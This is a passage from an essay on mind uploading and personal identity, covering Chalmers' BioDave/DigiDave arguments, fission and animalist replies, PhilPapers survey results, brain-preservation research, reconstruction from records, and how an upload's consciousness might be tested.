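But even gradual uploading, the safest method, may be fatal. If a person can't outlive their living brain tissue, it kills them as surely as scan-and-copy uploading does, only more slowly. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who have gone through it, the belief that it kills them will come to seem faintly ridiculous. That is a plausible prediction about what people would believe, but it isn't evidence that they would be right, because the friends would say they were still themselves whether or not they had survived. An upload made from a scan would say the same.

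## The argument that an upload is only a copy

A non-destructive scan would leave two people who both remember entering the scanner and claim to be the person who did. They can't both be right in the ordinary sense, because there are two of them.

Organisational invariance doesn't help to choose between them, because an exact twin would also share the original's organisation and experiences and would still be someone else. Chalmers concludes that personal identity is not an organisational invariant. So optimists about uploading need something that an upload has and a twin lacks. The obvious candidate is a causal link to the original. The upload remembers Dave's childhood because Dave remembered it, whereas a chance duplicate's memories would have no causal connection to his.

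### BioDave and DigiDave

Suppose that technicians uploaded Dave yesterday without harming his brain. BioDave has Dave's brain and body, and DigiDave is running on a computer. BioDave will naturally think of himself as the original and of DigiDave as a copy. Most people would probably agree. They might grant DigiDave some rights, but they would say that Dave's house and friends still belong with BioDave. The natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave isn't. Chalmers turns this into an argument for pessimism:

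1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the two procedures could use the same scan, program and computer. They differ only in whether Dave's brain, in another room, is destroyed, and destroying it doesn't seem to turn DigiDave into Dave.

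The argument is more vivid with a delay between scanning the brain and destroying it. The technicians scan Dave at noon, start DigiDave immediately, and tell BioDave that they will destroy his brain at one o'clock. BioDave would probably believe that he was about to die, and hearing that DigiDave was well wouldn't comfort him much. Shortening the delay to a minute or a second wouldn't seem to give him any reason to feel better, and with no delay the case is ordinary destructive uploading.

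This argument and the one in which gradual uploading is sped up until it is instant both go by small steps from a fairly clear case to the same disputed one. They reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them must contain a mistake. Optimists have three main ways of locating a mistake in the pessimist's argument.

### Survival that depends on a rival

According to closest-continuer theories, popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough. While BioDave exists, he is the closest continuer. If the technicians destroy the brain, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer, so he is Dave and the second premise is false.

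The drawback of this theory is that Dave's survival depends on things that have nothing to do with DigiDave. If the technicians destroy the brain and start the program on one computer, Dave survives. But if a colleague in another city starts the same program at the same moment, there are two equally close continuers, and on the usual version of the theory Dave survives as neither. So running a backup would kill him, although the first upload would feel no different and might never hear about the second.

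The theory makes a person's survival depend on whether rival copies exist. Many ordinary facts depend on rivals, such as whether a runner wins a race, but most people think that being alive tomorrow is not a status someone has in relation to others. Chalmers expects some readers to find this dependence unacceptable. It also makes the theory a poor guide for a patient, who would need to know about every other copy in the world to know whether they would survive.

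### One person in two places

A second option is to reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. BioDave has at least as good a claim, so he is Dave too. Since identity is transitive, DigiDave would then be BioDave. But BioDave now has a cold and DigiDave doesn't, so the same person would both have a cold and not have one.

Nobody feels BioDave's cold while looking at DigiDave's garden, and if BioDave learned a secret, DigiDave wouldn't know it. Someone could object that one person can be cold in one hand and warm in the other, but the comparison fails because that person can feel both.

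David Lewis proposed a cleverer way to keep identity. On his view, if one person seems to divide into two, there were two people all along, who shared a single body until they separated. BioDave and DigiDave would each have existed since Dave's birth, and neither would have died or turned into the other. Lewis's proposal is consistent, but it implies that the number of people sitting in Dave's chair last week depended on whether technicians uploaded him yesterday. It also implies that when Dave wondered "Will I wake up in the computer?", two people were thinking it, and the right answer was yes for DigiDave and no for BioDave.

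### Fission, and whether identity matters

The third option treats non-destructive uploading as fission, in which one thing divides into two, as happens naturally when an early embryo splits into identical twins. The twins are two different beings, so they can't both be numerically identical to the embryo, but it would be odd to call the split a death.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines surgeons separating the two halves of a patient's brain and putting each into a different body, where it works well and keeps the patient's memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say the patient had survived with it. When both halves survive, they can't both be the patient. But the first half is related to the patient exactly as it would have been if the second had failed, so it is hard to believe the patient has lost anything that matters.

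Parfit concluded that people care about identity only because it normally accompanies what he called relation R, which consists of psychological connections and continuity. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one person and two successors. Chalmers suggests calling this relation "survival". On this view, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, even though he is strictly identical to at most one of them.

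Given this reply, Dave has no reason to care about the closest-continuer problem. Whether DigiDave strictly counts as Dave may still depend on what happened to the brain, but Dave's relation R to DigiDave is the same either way.

Chalmers points out a practical problem: if Dave survives equally as both BioDave and the upload, it is unclear why BioDave should have more right to the house. The two could divide Dave's savings, but it is harder to see how they would divide his marriage, or which of them should serve any prison sentence he had received.

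BioDave's hour of waiting is a harder problem. Parfit considered a similar case, in which a faulty scanner leaves a man on Earth with a few days to live while his replica on Mars carries on his life. He thought the man's prospects were about as good as ordinary survival. By the same reasoning, BioDave loses only an hour of experiences that DigiDave won't remember, as a patient might lose an hour to a drug that causes amnesia. This follows from the view, but few people in BioDave's position would find it comforting.

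The comparison with a divided brain is also inexact. The two halves have equal claims to be the patient, since each is living tissue from the patient's own head. BioDave has the whole original brain and an unbroken stream of consciousness, while DigiDave has only psychological continuity through a scan. A pessimist can therefore accept that people survive when their brains divide but deny that they survive as uploads. The fission reply shows how someone could survive as an upload without being identical to it, but it doesn't show that psychological continuity is enough for survival. Chalmers still considers the reply the optimist's best answer, and his own instincts favour optimism.

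Michael Cerullo developed this answer further in *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015). He argues that biological, psychological and closest-continuer theories all fail to deal with uploading, and proposes *psychological branching identity* instead. On his theory, a person's consciousness continues wherever their psychological structure does, even in more than one place. After a non-destructive scan, Dave's consciousness would continue in both the brain and the computer.

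Cerullo claims that Dave himself will continue as both BioDave and DigiDave, not just that he will have two successors who resemble him. If Dave asks before the scan whether he will wake up in the hospital or in a virtual room, Cerullo's answer is that he will wake up in each, though nobody will experience both. But the relation that Cerullo calls identity can't be numerical identity, because it links Dave to BioDave and to DigiDave without making those two the same person. It is closer to Parfit's relation R, with the added claim that consciousness itself branches. A frightened patient would most want to hear that added claim, but a pessimist will say that it is the part that needs proof. Cerullo and the pessimist agree on how DigiDave's psychology came from Dave's, but disagree about whether this is enough for Dave's own consciousness to continue in DigiDave.

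### Theories on which people are organisms or brains

So far the pessimist's case has rested on intuitions about DigiDave, but biological theories of identity give a reason for them. According to animalism, the best-known of these theories, each person is a human animal. DigiDave isn't a human animal, so on this view he isn't Dave, whether or not BioDave exists.

The philosopher Eric Olson argues for animalism without mentioning copies. The animal in your chair has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If you aren't that animal, two beings are thinking your thoughts, and it is hard to see how you could know which one you are. The simplest solution is that you are the animal.

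Brain transplants are an awkward case for animalism. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say that you had gone with it. Animalism implies that you would stay behind in your original body, as you would if you had donated any other organ. A theory on which people are their brains, or need them to survive, avoids this result and still rules out survival by scanning, because a scan doesn't move the brain.

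Both theories are clearer about identity than about what a patient should want. A human animal can live for years in an irreversible coma, so on the animalist view the person is still there, but few people would see much value for themselves in surviving that way. Some defenders of animalism accept that identity and rational self-concern don't always go together. If they don't, someone could agree that DigiDave isn't Dave and still think Dave has as much reason to care about DigiDave's future as about his own. So a biological theory supports refusing to be uploaded only if it comes with a reason to care about the survival of the organism or the brain.

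### Jumping from one place to another

According to Chalmers, Corabi and Schneider's case against uploading starts from the way objects move. If a scanner in Australia destroyed someone's brain and a computer in the United States then started the upload, the person would have gone from one country to the other without passing through any of the places in between. Corabi and Schneider think objects don't behave like this, so the person in America would be somebody new. Their argument doesn't require people to be organisms.

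Chalmers replies with examples of objects that can jump from one place to another. Yale University moved to New Haven in its early years, and he imagines an official decree moving it there all at once. A database can also move from one computer to another while the original is erased. Corabi and Schneider could answer that universities are not fundamental parts of nature. But they mean their argument to apply if materialism is true, and in that case people aren't fundamental either. If people were immaterial souls, there would be little reason to expect them to obey the rules for physical objects.

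These examples show that some objects can jump, but they are weaker evidence that a person can. A university can move by decree because an institution's location depends partly on what people decide. A database can move because it consists of information, and any accurate copy will do. A pessimist can accept both points and still say that a person is more like a particular tree, which nobody can move by decree or by sending a description of it.

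Corabi and Schneider think that gradual uploading involves the same kind of jump, although Chalmers denies that there is any single moment when the copy begins. Their second argument begins with the premise that if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, someone's consciousness could continue in several places at once. If the same gradual process could send Dave to two computers, it would raise all the difficulties about BioDave and DigiDave again.

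Chalmers doubts the premise. Early in a gradual upload, almost all of Dave's brain is still biological, and a replacement part belongs to the system only if it exchanges signals with the rest. Suppose someone builds two copies of each part. If one copy only records what is happening, it is a backup and isn't part of Dave's mind. If both send the same signals to the brain, Dave has a single mind with duplicate parts, as an aeroplane may have two computers doing the same job. The two sets of parts might eventually separate and run independently, but that would be fission, much like slowly dividing someone's brain while they are awake. In that case, uploading would raise no difficulty that fission doesn't already raise.

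This seems correct but incomplete. It shows that a patient's mind needn't divide during gradual uploading, and a clinic could avoid the problem by building only one copy. But if the possibility of a second copy shows that the first isn't Dave, the same reasoning would count against people who never upload, since surgeons could in principle divide their brains too. Corabi and Schneider answered Chalmers in 2014 and remained pessimistic about both methods, because they thought the same issues arise for each. They also doubted that either method would produce even a *continuation* of the person, so weakening the goal from strict identity to survival wouldn't satisfy them.

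### Sending a letter and sending a fax

Goldwater offers an explanation of why a database can jump and a person can't. As a child, he was puzzled that his father's fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line and still have the paper afterwards. Only the information had travelled, and a machine at the other end had printed it on a different sheet. He thinks uploading works the same way, so scanning Dave's brain and sending the data sends Dave only if Dave *is* the information.

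He compares a novelist with a painter. If every existing copy of a novel were destroyed after someone had scanned the text, the novelist could be satisfied that the novel had survived. A painter whose canvas burned would not feel the same about a perfect reproduction. Philosophers would call a novel an abstract object, which can be present in many copies at once, and a painting a concrete particular, which can be in only one place.

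The optimist about uploading faces a dilemma. If people are like novels, uploading can preserve them, but a person could then have many instances, just as a novel has many copies, and none would have a special claim to be the real one. If people are like paintings, an upload is only a reproduction. Goldwater argues that people are like paintings on all the leading theories, whether a person is a soul, an animal, something that an animal's body constitutes, or a being defined by its memories.

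Memory theories of personal identity seem friendly to uploading, so it is surprising that the thought experiments behind them don't support it. John Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's memories with it, and later philosophers imagined brain transplants. Goldwater points out that in both cases the memories travel inside the thing that holds them, the soul or the brain. Uploading is more like faxing a letter than posting it, because it sends the information and leaves the paper behind.

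Some philosophers think the first side of the dilemma is hopeless. Parfit said nobody could love an abstract type as they love a person, and Olson says abstract objects don't do anything. Goldwater replies that people do love symphonies, that an author can revise a novel itself and not just one copy, and that an abstract person could act through a physical body. The view would also solve the puzzle about BioDave and DigiDave, who could be two instances of one person without being the same instance. Goldwater doesn't claim the view is true. One alarming consequence is that killing BioDave would destroy one copy of Dave but leave Dave himself unharmed. Like Walker's theory of people as types, the view seems to leave out what BioDave would be afraid of losing.

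The second side is weaker than it looks. Two players may stop a chess game in London, telephone the position to Paris and finish on another board. This is a particular game, with its own beginning and end, yet it continues in a new place because someone sent information, without sending the pieces. A psychological theorist can say that a person's life may continue in the same way. Dave would still be a concrete particular, and the signal would connect the earlier part of his life to the later part.

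Goldwater considers a similar proposal, that a person is a whole made up of stages at different times, some in a brain and some in a computer. He objects that philosophers who believe in such wholes also believe in arbitrary ones, such as the early stages of Napoleon together with the later stages of the International Space Station, and Napoleon didn't become a space station. That is true, but DigiDave's first thoughts depend in detail on Dave's last ones, and nothing comparable links the space station to Napoleon. The optimist can add that a life continues only if it doesn't branch, which prevents one concrete person from being in two places. Goldwater sets this distinction aside. But adding this condition brings back the closest-continuer problem, because if a second copy were made, the person wouldn't survive. The chess game isn't decisive either, because the rules of chess and the players'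 agreement help determine what counts as the same game, as a decree does for a university.

Optimists also need to say what sort of thing the uploaded Dave would be. *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (Brenner, 2024) examines several answers, including that there are no selves and that uploaded people would be immaterial souls, computers, parts of computers, or patterns. If they would be patterns, the novelist's side of Goldwater's dilemma applies. If DigiDave is a computer, Dave was once flesh and has become a machine, which is easier to believe if the machine grew out of his brain than if it was in another country.

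Nanotransfer isn't clearly a case of either replacing parts or sending information, the two categories Goldwater distinguishes. If the devices pass each neuron's work to an outside computer, more and more of a single working system lies outside Dave's skull. If the computer's circuits count as parts of Dave, he can end up entirely inside the computer without anyone sending a copy of him there.

### What philosophers believe

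The index PhilPapers surveyed philosophers about teletransportation in 2009 and again in 2020, when it also asked about uploading. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the uploading question as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The 2020 figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer.

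| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter, 2009 | 38 | 31 | 31 |
| Teletransporter that uses new matter, 2020 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 28 | 54 | 18 |

Philosophers' apparent turn against the teletransporter between the two surveys is probably due mostly to a change in who answered. The 2009 survey covered 99 leading departments, and the 2020 survey covered a much larger and more varied group. Among comparable departments, on a slightly different count, the share choosing survival stayed at 36 per cent and the share choosing death rose only from 31 to 34 per cent.

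The uploading result may also be skewed by who chose to answer. PhilPapers required only a sixth of participants to answer the question, and the others could choose to answer it. About a thousand people did. However, the answer "death" led by about two to one among those required to answer as well, and correcting for gender and speciality made almost no difference. Only 23 per cent of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, so the views of the rest on uploading are unknown.

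In 2009, most supporters of psychological theories of identity thought that people would survive the teletransporter. Chalmers reports that among supporters of biological theories, 70 per cent thought that people would die and 12 per cent thought that they would survive. In 2020, about 44 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory, but only 28 per cent thought that people would survive uploading. The two groups of respondents differed, but the gap suggests that many philosophers who think psychology determines identity still don't expect to survive uploading.

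Doubts about consciousness may explain part of this. Someone who thinks an emulation would feel nothing will probably choose "death", even if they would happily step into a teletransporter that rebuilt them in flesh. Only 39 per cent of those who answered another question accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. The share choosing "death" was 14 points higher for uploading than for the teletransporter, which is a very rough measure of how much the change from flesh to silicon matters to philosophers. The other 40 points would then reflect doubts about surviving as any kind of copy.

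The wording also leaves out details that the arguments depend on. "Brain replaced by digital emulation" could describe a hundred months of careful surgery or a scanner that destroys the brain in a second. Someone who thinks people survive the first but not the second would have had to guess which one the question referred to, so the result isn't evidence that most philosophers reject gradual uploading in particular.

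The survey shows that neither optimism nor pessimism is a fringe view among people who have thought about such questions, but it can't show which is right. Philosophers share many of the same thought experiments and intuitions, so a thousand of their answers are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones would be, and nobody has ever been able to check an answer against a known case of survival. A patient who still treated the survey as a set of odds, ignoring the other answers, would put the chance of surviving destructive uploading at about one in three. That would be a terrible bet for a healthy person, but perhaps a reasonable one for somebody who was about to die anyway.

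## Whether survival is a deep fact, and uploading people who have died

The arguments for and against surviving an upload mostly assume that one answer is right, but Chalmers isn't sure of that. Suppose somebody knew every physical and causal detail of Dave's destructive upload, and everything that Dave and DigiDave thought and felt at each moment. They could apparently still ask whether Dave had survived, and either answer would fit everything they knew. Perhaps they are missing a further fact, or perhaps there is nothing more to know.

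### Whether there is anything left to find out

On the *further-fact view*, a name that Chalmers takes from Parfit, someone could know all the physical and mental facts and still not know whether a person survived. The mental facts here include what somebody thinks and feels at particular times, but not whether a stream of consciousness continued from one time to another. Chalmers treats the view as a claim about knowledge, so a materialist can accept it. A stronger version adds a nonphysical self, whose persistence is the missing fact. Either version is compatible with the usual theories of identity. Survival might always go with psychological continuity, or always with a living brain, but nobody could work out which from the physical and mental facts alone.

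The view is attractive because of how uploading looks to the person facing it. The night before the scan, Dave can imagine waking up in the computer, but he can also imagine never waking again while somebody else wakes up with his memories. The two futures would look identical to an observer, but to Dave they are very different. The view also suits people who, like Chalmers, think the physical facts leave questions about consciousness open, since they may expect the same of the self. Only 12 per cent of philosophers in the 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards it. Chalmers reports that 47 per cent of that group thought the teletransporter would kill people and 33 per cent thought people would survive it.

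On the *deflationary view*, once we know how Dave is related to DigiDave, there is nothing more to find out about whether he survives. Suppose a restaurant closes, and two years later its cook opens another across town with the same name and menu. Someone who knows all this doesn't need to investigate whether it is the same restaurant. Likewise, some biological, causal and psychological relations link Dave to DigiDave and others don't, and there is no further fact about his survival. People also want what Chalmers calls *Edenic survival*, the simple persistence of a self that we might imagine having had in the Garden of Eden, but on this view nobody has ever had it, even from one day to the next.

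Chalmers has a good reason to take this view of survival seriously even though he rejects the same view of consciousness. He thinks we are certain that we are conscious but not that we have Edenic survival. No present experience could show that the same self had yesterday's experiences. Someone assembled this morning with false memories would feel just as sure of having existed last week. The feeling of having persisted is therefore poor evidence for Edenic survival, and there is little other evidence for it. This weakens the case for a further fact but doesn't rule one out.

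Parfit argued that further facts about survival would require a separately existing self. He thought science, along with cases of partial teletransportation and divided brains, made such a self implausible. Chalmers finds this inconclusive. He sees no reason the self would have to interfere with the laws of physics, and he thinks divided brains are a problem only if survival has to be all or nothing.

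He also has some sympathy for a halfway position, though he doesn't endorse it. On this view, a self might persist only as long as a single stream of consciousness. Everyone would then lose Edenic survival in dreamless sleep, so scanning a sleeping patient would cause no further loss of that kind.

Chalmers can't decide between the further-fact and deflationary views. The table gives his verdicts on each method, assuming that the uploads are conscious.

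| Method | If there is a further fact | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Plausibly survival | Close to as good as ordinary survival |
| Destructive scan | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |
| Non-destructive | Survival as both people if one stream of consciousness splits; otherwise unclear | Reasonably close to as good, though the original may have the better claim to be the person |
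| Reconstruction from records | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |

"Otherwise unclear" is an inference. Chalmers gives no separate verdict on a non-destructive scan if there is a further fact about survival, but such a scan gives the upload no more continuity with Dave than a destructive one does. Gradual uploading does well on both views because Chalmers thinks little question about survival remains once we know that a stream of consciousness continued.

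The deflationary verdicts look more hopeful partly because the standard is lower. On this view, uploading is nearly as good as waking up only because waking up amounts to less than people supposed. Chalmers also says that keeping the same living brain adds at most a little value, but the deflationary view doesn't establish that. He describes it as holding that no single relation counts as "the" relation of survival, and that each gives people some reason to care about their successors. A patient could therefore care a great deal about their living brain and rather little about their memories, and for that patient a scan would be a poor substitute for ordinary life.

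### People who die before the technology exists

Gradual uploading requires a living brain, so anyone who dies before it becomes available can't use it. Chalmers thinks he may die too early himself. The remaining possibilities he sees are that someone preserves his brain or that a superintelligence reconstructs him from records.

If future doctors could get a preserved brain working again, the patient would be like somebody waking from a long coma, and it would be natural to say that the patient had survived. The patient could then upload gradually. Or the doctors could scan the brain without reactivating it, which would be ordinary scan-and-copy uploading after a long delay and would raise the same doubts. If they both scanned and reactivated the brain, an optimist could call it fission, while a pessimist would say that only the reactivated person was the patient.

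As Chalmers points out, anyone who arranges preservation now has to leave instructions, so their views about identity already matter. Those views can also affect which preservation method they choose. Aldehydes fix tissue by linking its proteins together, which prevents decay and keeps the fine structure in place, but nobody knows how to undo the links and restart the brain. Cooling the brain with antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants makes reactivation easier to imagine but can shrink the tissue badly. Someone who thinks that only a reactivated brain would be them therefore has a reason to choose cryoprotectants, even though that method currently keeps less visible detail.

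### Whether a preserved brain keeps the memories

Preservation can work only if a brain's structure holds the important information after its activity has stopped. In the 2024 review *Structural brain preservation*, Andrew McKenzie, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues argue that it does. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely unaffected. Some avalanche victims have also recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. None of these people's brains were fixed with chemicals or turned to glass, so their recovery shows only that long-term memories can survive a pause in activity. Short-term memories probably depend on activity, so a preserved patient would probably lose their last thoughts.

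Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists whether structure is enough. Of the 312 who responded, 33 specialised in the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had work listed in the programmes of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Respondents disagreed about how detailed a measurement would need to be to read a memory.

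The researchers then described an animal's brain preserved in a laboratory under ideal conditions, by fixation and then cold storage. They asked how likely it was that the brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41 per cent. They also asked whether someone could in theory use such a brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40 per cent if the builder had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if the builder had recordings from the animal's own brain cells.

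The answers on decoding clustered near 10 and 75 per cent, so the median of 41 mostly reflects a split between doubters and optimists. The first two medians are also oddly close, since emulating an animal with all its long-term memories presumably takes far more information than decoding a few of them. Perhaps many respondents thought that preservation keeps either nearly everything or nearly nothing, but some described their answers as "wild speculation".

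Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group replied. The specialists gave a lower median for decoding than the conference group, 30 per cent against 50, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers aren't neutral, since one is affiliated with a foundation that promotes preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death. But the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so they probably didn't attract enthusiasts for preservation in particular.

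Physicians were more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. They described a patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, whose biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses. The physicians gave a median probability of 25.5 per cent that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information needed for long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be technologically possible, even in the distant future. Asked more generally about some form of revival after preservation, 28 per cent found it plausible and 47 per cent implausible.

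Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5 per cent with the 22 per cent of people who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They admit that the uncertainty is of a different kind, which makes the comparison rather misleading. Researchers got the 22 per cent by counting patients who survived. The physicians were judging whether a brain would still contain certain information, and they had no successful cases to go on because nobody has ever revived a preserved patient.

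### What preservation experiments have shown

Both surveys assumed excellent preservation, and laboratories can come close to it with animals. In 2018 a team at the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving synaptic connections across a whole pig brain, in a way compatible with centuries of storage. People are harder to preserve, partly because teams must legally wait until the heart has stopped, and the brain starts to deteriorate without blood. In 2026 a team associated with the company Nectome described a version of the method adapted for use after physician-assisted death. According to Future Timeline (2026), the adapted method preserved the fine structure of pig brains well, but other scientists had not yet reviewed the work.

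A less carefully timed death gives a worse result. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on another 2026 preprint, describes brain samples from a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and three hours passed before anyone began pumping in cryoprotectant. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples were severely shrunken but had no obvious ice damage, and the researchers could still identify synapses. According to the preprint's abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, partly diluting the cryoprotectant restored the normal shapes of some cells. In rabbits, the same chemical shrank the brain enough to obscure anatomical detail. The human samples came from only one person, and seeing synapses in them doesn't show that every connection could be traced through a whole brain.

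Another group got preserved brain tissue working again. German, Akdas and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, used vitrification, which cools tissue into a glassy state without forming ice. FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026) reports that they cooled a rodent's hippocampus to −130 °C. After thawing, it produced electrical signals spontaneously and could again process the kind of stimulation used to study learning. The recovery was short-term, but it occurred both in slices and in tissue from whole brains that the team had vitrified in place.

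Whole brains are much harder to cryopreserve than slices. As BBC Science Focus's *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* explains, cryoprotectants can soak into a slice from every side, but in an intact brain they have to travel through blood vessels and cross the blood-brain barrier. Uneven thawing could also crack the tissue. German himself says the study is "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". A piece of hippocampus also can't show whether the mouse would still have known its way around a maze.

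Experiments on roundworms come closer to testing memory. Researchers trained worms, then cryopreserved and revived them, and the worms still behaved as they had learned to. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of those researchers, notes that nobody has independently replicated this result. A worm's nervous system is also far simpler than a person's.

For people, the case for preservation still rests on inferring from intact synapses that the memories are there too. This inference is reasonable if most neuroscientists are right about where memories are stored, but nobody has decoded a memory from a preserved human brain. The neuroscientists' median date for the first human emulation was 2125, so a brain preserved today might have to wait a century, though an intelligence explosion could shorten the wait.

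### Rebuilding someone from records

Most people will leave no preserved brain, so any uploads of them would have to be made from records. Chalmers hopes that a superintelligence could use its general knowledge of human beings to add a great deal to those records. A recording of a woman's voice might reveal where she grew up, which would narrow down what she learned at school and which songs she knew. He thinks that detailed brain images and a great deal of video might make it possible to produce something close to a functional isomorph.

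But different people could still have left the same records. Suppose twenty events in the woman's life could each have gone one of two ways, and each affected her memories but left no other trace. Then 2²⁰ different minds, or about a million, would fit the records. A real life contains far more than twenty such events.

A rough calculation shows how large the gap could be. Suppose the details that distinguish her brain from other people's amount to only one bit for every thousand synapses, which is an invented figure. With 100 trillion synapses, that makes 100 billion bits. A million words of letters and diaries contain perhaps 10 million bits, so even if every bit revealed something new about her brain, they would supply only one ten-thousandth of the total. Video contains many more bits, but most of them describe her surroundings. Many of the missing details wouldn't matter to her or anyone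 else, but nobody knows how many would.

A superintelligence could fill the gaps with its best guesses. In the simpler example, it could also build all one million candidates, but nobody could tell which one had the right memories, and that one would have them only by luck.

Chalmers concludes that reconstruction might be reasonably close to ordinary survival, but he is considering an upload that is at least close to a functional isomorph of the original person. Good brain scans might be enough to build one, but letters and home videos almost certainly wouldn't be.

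Somebody would also have to want to reconstruct the dead person. Chalmers considers leaving money in a bank account to pay for his own reconstruction, but he doubts that today's financial system would still matter after an intelligence explosion. Instead, his strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

### The twin objection

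An accurate reconstruction of Chalmers would be an equally accurate reconstruction of his imaginary molecule-for-molecule twin. It can't be both of them, so it seems more like a new twin waking up than either of them coming back.

Chalmers suggests that a defender could reply by pointing to the causal link. If the builder used scans of Chalmers, the upload's memories come from his life and not his twin's. But he isn't fully satisfied. If two identical scans are on a shelf, it is hard to see how a technician could bring a wholly different person into being by picking up one instead of the other.

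The same difficulty affects every upload made from a scan, since a fresh scan of Chalmers would also match his twin. The reply is better than it may seem, because an object's history can matter even if it leaves no trace. Of two identical wedding rings, one is yours because of what happened at your wedding. It is still strange that something as important as who comes back to life could depend on which scan the technician picked up.

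On the deflationary view, nothing so important depends on which scan the technician used. The upload resembles both twins equally and has a causal link to one of them, and there is no further fact about who has woken up. If there is such a fact, the choice of scan might determine it, but nobody could find out by comparing the files. Real twins have different memories, so a builder would never face exactly this problem, but the objection shows how much depends on the causal link.

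### What would make a reconstruction more than an imitation

A reconstruction would first have to match the person's inner organisation as well as their behaviour, or it would be only a simulation.

The upload's memories would also have to be accurate because of what happened to the person. Suppose the woman spent an afternoon on a beach with her brother, and the builder learned this from a photograph. The upload remembers the brother because he was there. If a cousin had gone instead, the photograph would have been different, and so would the upload's memory. But if the builder had no photograph and guessed that she went with her brother from the fact that many children do, the memory would be accurate by coincidence, though it would feel the same to the upload.

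Links of this kind would have to account for most of what was distinctive about her, though no theory specifies how much. We don't usually say that people with severe amnesia have died, but they still have the same living brain. A reconstruction would not, so it would need to preserve more of her memories and character. An upload from a well-preserved brain might meet this standard. If a superintelligence had only her letters and some films, it would have to invent most of her mind.

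## How anyone could tell that uploading had worked

Suppose Dave's upload starts running, remembers the operation, and says it is Dave and feels fine. A faithful upload would say this whether or not it was conscious and whether or not Dave had died, so asking it can't settle either question.

### What an upload's word is worth

An upload's report that it is conscious is evidence of consciousness only if a conscious upload is more likely to make that report than an unconscious one. A faithful upload of someone who believed they were conscious will say it is conscious whether or not it is. Someone who thought beforehand that the upload had a 60 per cent chance of being conscious should therefore still think so after a long and moving conversation with it.

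An unconscious upload could claim to be conscious without lying. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) writes that if somebody challenged the claim, the upload would perform the machine equivalent of introspection and then insist on it more firmly.

If Dave's upload were conscious, it would know that it was, though it couldn't prove this to anyone else. It couldn't know in the same way that it was Dave, because a new person with Dave's memories would feel just as sure of being him. If Dave died during the operation, he couldn't tell anyone, and the upload wouldn't remember his death.

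A person can doubt that an upload is conscious without doubting that their neighbours are, even though nobody can prove either. Each of us knows that our own brain is conscious, and other people have the same kind of brain and behave similarly. An upload also behaves similarly but has no living tissue, and people disagree about whether the tissue matters.

### What technicians could test

Technicians could still learn a great deal about the copy's accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several tests for a brain emulation. Researchers can hold back some recordings of the original brain while building the model, then check whether the model predicts them. They can stimulate or silence particular neurons and compare the model's responses with the original's. They can also give the model a simulated or robotic body and compare how it and the original behave. There is no agreed standard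 yet for how well a model has to do on these tests.

Memory would be an obvious thing to test. Before the scan, Dave could write ten questions about private events, each with four plausible options, and seal the correct answers. An upload that was only guessing would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. Dave himself might answer one or two differently a month later, so it would be fairer to compare the upload's consistency with that of living people who answer the same questions twice.

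Gradual replacement allows a closer check, because a device can run beside its neuron before taking over. Technicians can compare the signals the device would have sent with those the neuron did send. But a week of agreement covers only that week's conditions. A device that left out the effect of some hormone might match its neuron until the patient fell ill or had a fright. After a destructive scan, technicians can't make new comparisons with the living brain, so they have to rely on recordings made beforehand.

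These tests can raise a patient's confidence only up to a point. Suppose Dave thinks that a faithful copy has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious, that an unfaithful one has none, and that his copy has a 50 per cent chance of being faithful. He should then think that his copy has a 40 per cent chance of being conscious. If excellent tests raise his confidence in the copy's fidelity to 99 per cent, that chance rises to about 79 per cent. Further tests of fidelity can't raise it above 80 per cent, because they give him no new reason to think that faithful copies are conscious.

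An article from IEET compares brain models with artificial hearts. Engineers can work out which features of a heart to copy because they can measure whether the artificial one pumps blood, but nobody can measure from outside whether a model of a brain has kept the features that matter for consciousness.

### Schneider's chip test

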